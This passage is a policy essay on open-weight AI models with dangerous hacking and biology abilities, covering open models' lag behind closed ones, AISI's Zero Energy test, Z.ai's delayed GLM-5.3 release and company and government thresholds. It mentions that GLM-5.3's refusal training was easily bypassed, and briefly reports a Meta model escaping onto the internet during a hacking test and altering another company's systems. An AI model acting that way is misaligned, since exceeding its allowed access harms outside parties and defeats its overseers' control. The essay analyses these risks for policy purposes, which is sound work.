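| CAISI, September | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
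| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 |

CAISI's and Barry's estimates of the lead differ by two or three months for the same model and skill. A planner could reasonably use an estimate of four to seven months for hacking, but shouldn't count on the upper end.

### What open models might do in 2027

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy has no weakness planted for the model to find, and it follows many standard defensive practices. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

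GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI hadn't seen in its networks before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

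AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the models ran with their hacking safeguards off, so the results don't reflect what ordinary customers can do. Testing without safeguards makes the results more relevant to open-weight models, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. But the test was easier than a real attack because there were no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

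GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. If open models are still four to seven months behind, one will match it between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Results on the network The Last Ones give some support for a date that early. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network, and Kimi K3 completed it in July, though in only one of ten attempts.

But the gap has varied. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek's V3 trailed closed models by 9.8 months in December 2024, and its V4-Pro trailed by 2.2 months in 2026. If the gap for GPT-6.2 Astra falls between those two figures, an open-weight model would match it between late January and mid-September 2027.

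Large jumps are especially hard to predict. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek published R1, the first highly capable open model of this kind, four months later. Yet on the tasks that *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* examines, open models still hadn't caught up with o1 after 11 months. Open developers can evidently copy the idea behind an advance long before they match its results.

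AISI warned in July that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview on some exploit tests within five months, but that is only one case. The lead could grow if the next jump requires more computing power than open developers have, or if they stop publishing their best models. If someone stole a closed model's weights and posted them, the lead would end immediately.

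### How long defence takes

Whether a lead of four to seven months is enough depends on what defenders have to do in that time. The times below are rough estimates, except the one for Covid-19.

| Defence | Time needed | Likely state after four to seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a browser update that already exists | Hours to weeks | Finished for most users |
| Finding and repairing old flaws in widely used software | Months | Well advanced |
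| Replacing outdated equipment in hospitals and factories | Years | Barely begun |
| Screening all orders for synthetic DNA | Years | Barely begun |
| Vaccinating people against a new virus | 11 months to the first doses for Covid-19 | Not begun, because nobody knows the virus yet |

A short lead helps defenders most in software, because a company can repair a flaw once and send the update to everyone. Early access to Mythos Preview gave defenders time to find thousands of flaws.

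The lead helps mostly with flaws that already exist, though. Programmers keep adding new ones, which defenders must find before attackers do. In October, Epoch AI researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that were visible in Firefox's public code but hadn't yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. An attacker would only have to get someone to click once. Several months of early access to a closed model can't prevent this, because posting the fix reveals the flaw. The developer has to shorten the delay between posting a fix and delivering it.

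Organisations that run software are slower than those that write it. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from David Chismon of the NCSC that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason is that an attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a server by mistake, while a hospital whose own agent did so would have caused the outage it was trying to prevent.

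Organisations also need increasingly strong defences. A company that spent this winter adopting good practice might be safe from a model at GLM-5.2's level, but Zero Energy already follows much of that practice. When AISI published the result, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Few small organisations could do that by the spring.

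The same lead helps defenders much less in biology. Many suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders, but a customer they turn away can try one that doesn't. Closing that gap takes laws in every country with a supplier, and few legislatures pass a law in seven months. Enforcing it takes longer. Vaccines are an even harder problem. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first people outside trials received fully tested vaccines that December, after well over a million recorded deaths. Work on a vaccine for an engineered virus couldn't start until somebody had found the virus, so a longer warning about the AI model wouldn't make the vaccine arrive sooner. It would only give governments more time for general preparations, such as building vaccine factories and stockpiling masks.

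Some weaknesses can't be fixed. The pseudonymous Random Developer (2025), in *Random Developer's Shortform*, points out that the usual rule in computer security is to tell the people who can fix a flaw, and then to warn the public if they don't. That rule depends on the flaw being fixable, but many weaknesses in the physical world aren't, or can only be reduced at great expense. For these, D has no upper limit, so no lead is long enough to make publication safe, though delaying it by a month still avoids a month of danger.

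### Waiting for a small disaster

Scott Alexander draws a different conclusion from the lead. He expects governments to ban open models after a first small disaster, and argues in Astral Codex Ten that people who fear these models should state their predictions honestly and then wait. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly, often too strongly, once one has begun, and he cites the September 11 attacks, Covid-19 and the Hugging Face break-in as examples. He therefore considers pressing for action in advance worth the political downsides only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, but not of hacking or bioterrorism.

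He relies partly on closed models' lead over open ones, which he says has been about six months for several years and expects to continue. If companies learned to align their closed models while open ones remained dangerous, the closed models would have those six months to warn people and help them prepare. Six months is a fair average of the published estimates, but the gap has varied much more than he suggests.

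Alexander also sees a benefit in waiting, because people who own their AI outright would be freer than people who depend on a company's terms of service. He would like to give open weights a chance to work. He would be shocked if defenders avoided even a small disaster, but he thinks there is little to lose by finding out whether they can.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that danger will grow slowly enough to produce a warning. Zero Energy is a discouraging example. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, and GPT-6 Astra got through in every completed run, so AISI never saw a model that succeeded occasionally. (A pass-or-fail result can hide gradual progress. On The Last Ones, where AISI counts steps, models improved more smoothly.)

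A shorter warning stage makes a warning much less likely. If there are ten bioterrorism attempts a year and each has a 2 in 42 chance of being fatal, the chance of at least one fatal attack is about 62% over two years but only 15% over four months. Alexander expects hacking to alarm people anyway, and the attacks since September may be the first test of that. So far the FBI and the NCSC have responded with alerts and security advice, a much milder reaction than the panic he predicts.

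Even a prompt government response would come after the model was published. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and the much stronger GLM-5.3 about ten weeks apart. If a government took six months to pass a ban after a disaster, developers working at that pace could publish two more generations of models first, and anyone who had downloaded them could keep their copies. *You can't patch yesterday's AI* (Mcmurchie, 2026) adds that later advances in safety don't protect models already released. By 2035 it may be trivial to get around the safeguards of a 2026 model, while its knowledge of biology would be just as deadly.

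Waiting is therefore a more reasonable policy for hacking than for biology. An old hacking model becomes less useful as software is patched, so a government that acts late can still limit the damage. Instructions for making a pathogen don't lose their usefulness in the same way, and the first successful attack could be large.

Governments could also act on a warning that comes before anyone is harmed. Closed models usually have dangerous abilities first, so an institute such as AISI can measure one months before anyone can download a model that has it. Alexander would probably reply that the public ignores test results until something goes wrong. But a government could agree in advance on the result that would trigger action, so it wouldn't have to win support for acting during the few months of the lead.

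## The lines that companies and governments have drawn

Few governments have agreed in advance what anyone must do if a test result is worrying. Companies have written most of the limits, and the laws on the most capable models largely leave each developer to choose its own threshold.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In hacking, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems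 without human help.

OpenAI can release a model that reaches High once safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well. This condition is much easier to meet with a closed model, because OpenAI can't enforce filters and monitoring once the weights are public. High is therefore in practice its limit for open weights. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT agent as High in biology and released it with filters and monitoring. Less than three weeks later, it published the weights of gpt-oss, after worst-case fine-tuning had failed to bring that model up to High.

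OpenAI's best closed models are now past that limit. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in hacking, and AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the rating. An open model that matched them in 2027 would be one level above the highest level at which OpenAI could plausibly publish weights itself.

However, the framework says OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. A competitor's release can therefore turn an absolute threshold into a marginal one.

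Meta published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025, when it still released its best models with open weights. The framework starts from possible disasters, such as an automated break-in to a fully updated company network, or the spread of known biological weapons to people with little or moderate skill. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of these, Meta stops development. If it would help significantly without making the whole attack possible, Meta doesn't release it until it has reduced the risk. Because of the word "uniquely," the threshold for stopping development depends on what else is available, so a model that meets it one year might not the next.

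It is hard to tell how Meta applied this. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) notes that Meta published the weights of Llama 4 two months later without a public assessment against the framework, though the framework didn't commit it to publishing one. In 2026, Meta introduced an updated Advanced AI Scaling Framework together with its closed model Muse Spark. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that in August Meta was planning to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta had just disclosed that a testing firm's mistake let version 1.1 onto the internet during a hacking test, and that the model altered another company's internal systems.

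### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company explained on the model page that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". It had trained the model to find flaws, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the designers intended. Z.ai said it needed about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Three days into the delay, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models nearly as good at hacking as the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

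According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Of these protections, only the refusal training remains when someone downloads the weights, and Fasano and colleagues later bypassed it easily. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the published model.

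The weights appeared in late August, on the 28th according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) or the 25th according to the Italian site noze (2026). The clearest change was in the licence. GLM-5.2 had the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model. GLM-5.3's licence is similar, but a company that offers the model to others as a service must pass a security review if it and its affiliates have more than $10 billion in yearly revenue. Z.ai decides the review's scope and method.

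That condition covers companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are among the hosts most likely to monitor their customers anyway. A small company can offer GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed without a review. Anyone can also use GLM-5.3-Flash without one, because it has the MIT licence. Flash has about 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the full model, and it built a Chrome exploit for about $20 in Anthropic's test. The clause may do more to protect Z.ai's own hosting business than to prevent attacks.

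It is much less clear whether the model itself changed. The model page has no results from the safety evaluation, and it lists the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores that Z.ai had announced two weeks earlier. Either Z.ai didn't reduce the model's hacking ability or it didn't publish new measurements. Cornelißen (2026), writing for the German site KIberblick, concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved. The model page and the news reports also don't mention any result that would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

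The delay still set a precedent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote a risk framework jointly with Z.ai, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying an open release. But two weeks is very little time to prepare when repairing old software takes months. It was also too short for CAISI, one of the main outside evaluators, which published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out.

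### American policy

The US government gave its first detailed answer in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA used marginal risk as its standard and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed indicators, and be ready to restrict some models later. The report was published before R1 was released and long before an open model could build a browser exploit.

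In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule exempted published weights, so a company needed a licence to send a model to one foreign customer but not to publish it for anyone to download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and its AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models.

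By the summer of 2026, US policy was inconsistent. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In July, officials accused Moonshot AI of training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and the Treasury Secretary said sanctions were "on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). Yet in August, MacCarthy reported that the administration's new voluntary safety review apparently didn't cover open-weight models.

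CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, does test them and publishes its findings, but it can't order a developer to withhold anything. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. It was faster with Kimi K3 because Moonshot offered the model as a service first. UK AISI and CAISI published their results a week after that launch, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. If the results had been alarming, that would have left a few days to persuade the company to wait.

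The mandatory tests proposed in Anthropic's July statement would be firmer. They would cover hacking, biology and alignment, and would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The statement doesn't specify how capable a model must be to need testing, or what result should stop a release, so whoever writes the law would have to decide both. David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model, which Amodei denied, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

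MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would go further and ban models that fail. He thinks a developer's plan to publish Muse Spark 1.2 is no reason to test it less carefully than version 1.1. That seems right, and if anything the permanence of a release is a reason to test it more. But a ban might violate the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. In 1999 a federal appeals panel treated encryption source code as speech, though the court later withdrew the ruling. Weights are a harder case because people can't read them the way they read source code.

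### What European and state laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of open models below this threshold are exempt from several documentation duties. Developers of models above it lose the exemption and must test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, each developer defines the risks it will accept. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, and it can require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

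Counting operations is easier than measuring danger, but it can miss a dangerous model. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token. Z.ai reported training GLM-5, an earlier model of nearly the same size, on 28.5 trillion tokens. Together, these figures imply about 6.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. Later training adds to that total, so GLM-5.3 could be above or below the European threshold. The Commission can also designate a model because of its abilities, and that power seems intended for models like GLM-5.3.

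California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which GLM-5.3 very probably didn't reach. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use, and report critical incidents within 15 days. The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't count information that people could already get from sources other than AI models. This in effect sets a fixed, pre-AI baseline, so a developer couldn't excuse one dangerous model by pointing to another.

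New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments then brought the law close to California's, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois adds a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

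All three laws mainly require disclosure, so a developer that writes a framework and follows it can still publish the weights. Reporting duties also work poorly after an open release, because the developer may learn of an incident only from the news.

### China's frameworks

China's binding 2023 rules require security assessments for AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that only posts weights for foreigners to download isn't offering such a service. The government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, lists the misuse of open models as a risk, but it is non-binding guidance.

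The more specific thresholds are voluntary too. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to release models whose risks they couldn't keep below them. Two years later Z.ai published GLM-5.2 without a safety framework. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross, and Concordia's later framework with Z.ai applies similar ideas to open-weight models.

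This could change quickly. Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits on new open-weight models. He doubts that a government so concerned with order will stay comfortable with its companies giving powerful hacking tools to anyone who wants them.

### Releasing models in tiers

CFG proposed in July 2025 that developers should demonstrate that a model is safe before releasing it openly. AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods, drawing on specialists in biology, chemistry and infrastructure. Most models would stay open. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it, under a process similar to applying for medical data from UK Biobank. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could not access the weights. CFG accepts that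 some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

Unlike a yes-or-no rule, this would preserve some of the research that makes open weights valuable. Its weak point is the middle tier. If each of m researchers has an independent chance q of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If 500 researchers each independently have a 0.2% chance of leaking a model's weights, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. LLaMA, which Meta offered only to approved researchers, leaked within about a week. A sandbox avoids this problem, so it looks like the better access tier for the most dangerous models, even though its operator could refuse access to a critic. CFG also leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds, to the institutes.

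| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Absolute, with a marginal exception: biology and chemistry, hacking, self-improvement | OpenAI | Safeguards before release |
| Meta, 2025 | Partly marginal: significant help with a catastrophic attack | Meta | No release at High, no further development at Critical |
| Z.ai, August 2026 | None published: unexpected hacking ability | Z.ai | About two weeks' delay |
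| Anthropic's proposal | Unspecified: hacking, biology, alignment | Legislators | Mandatory testing |
| EU | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by ability | Developer, then the Commission | Risk reduction, possibly withdrawal |
| California | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Developer | Published framework, incident reports |
| CFG's proposal | Absolute, with some weight for scientific benefit | AI safety institutes | Vetted downloads, sandbox or no access |

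### When a foreign developer crosses the line

Suppose that in the summer of 2027 a Chinese company publishes a model at OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. No American company's framework would bind the developer. The release could even loosen those frameworks. OpenAI could invoke its exception, and under Meta's 2025 wording no later model of equal ability would "uniquely" enable anything. California could at most fine the developer, and only if training the model took more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Commission could demand that the developer withdraw the model from Europe, but a company with no European business might ignore the demand.

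MacCarthy thinks a national ban could still achieve a lot. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on an American cloud, and US law applies to both. He compares the ban to laws on guns and child sexual abuse material, which people also break. The second comparison is better because abuse material, like model weights and unlike guns, can be copied. A ban would keep a model away from ordinary companies and some casual criminals, and it would make the necessary hardware harder to rent. It would be least likely to stop the most determined and best-equipped people.

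It would also have to be quick. By 2 September, about a week after the release, noze had counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3, though some were surely automated or repeated. People had already made compressed versions, and Cornelißen calculates that a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 could barely load one of medium quality. Chinese sites, which American law doesn't easily reach, also host weights.

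Export controls have the same timing problem. Khawam concludes that they can still work after developers lose control of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". The June directive shows how effective such a chokepoint can be, because Anthropic ran both models and could turn them off worldwide. A Chinese company's weights aren't exported from the United States, and American export rules generally exempt published software and information. An article in Just Security adds that controls on American open models would force developers to check every customer's identity, which would end open access while doing little about misuse in the United States.

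The remaining option is to restrict the computing needed to build the model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies based in China. Amodei also considers chips the most efficient point of control. Restricting them might delay or weaken the next model, but the record is not encouraging. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, in January 2025. The company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, with instructions for running the latter on Huawei's chips.

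GLM-5.3 also shows that further training can move a model from below the line to above it. Z.ai used the same base model as for GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Another group with enough computing power could try the same with weights that are already public, and a government that examined only new releases would miss it.

Only China's government has real power over Chinese developers. Amodei thinks Beijing might agree to limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too. MacCarthy sees a similar common interest in preventing cyberattacks and loss of control, and wanted Washington to raise it in talks due to begin in September. He argues that the United States would have more bargaining power if it required every model, open or closed, to pass its safety review before entering the American market.

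A modest first agreement could build on what Moonshot and Z.ai have already done. Each offered a model as a service before publishing its weights, Moonshot for a planned 11 days and Z.ai for about two weeks. If both countries required a longer interval, say two months, evaluators could finish their tests before the developer released the weights, though someone would still have to decide which results should stop the release.
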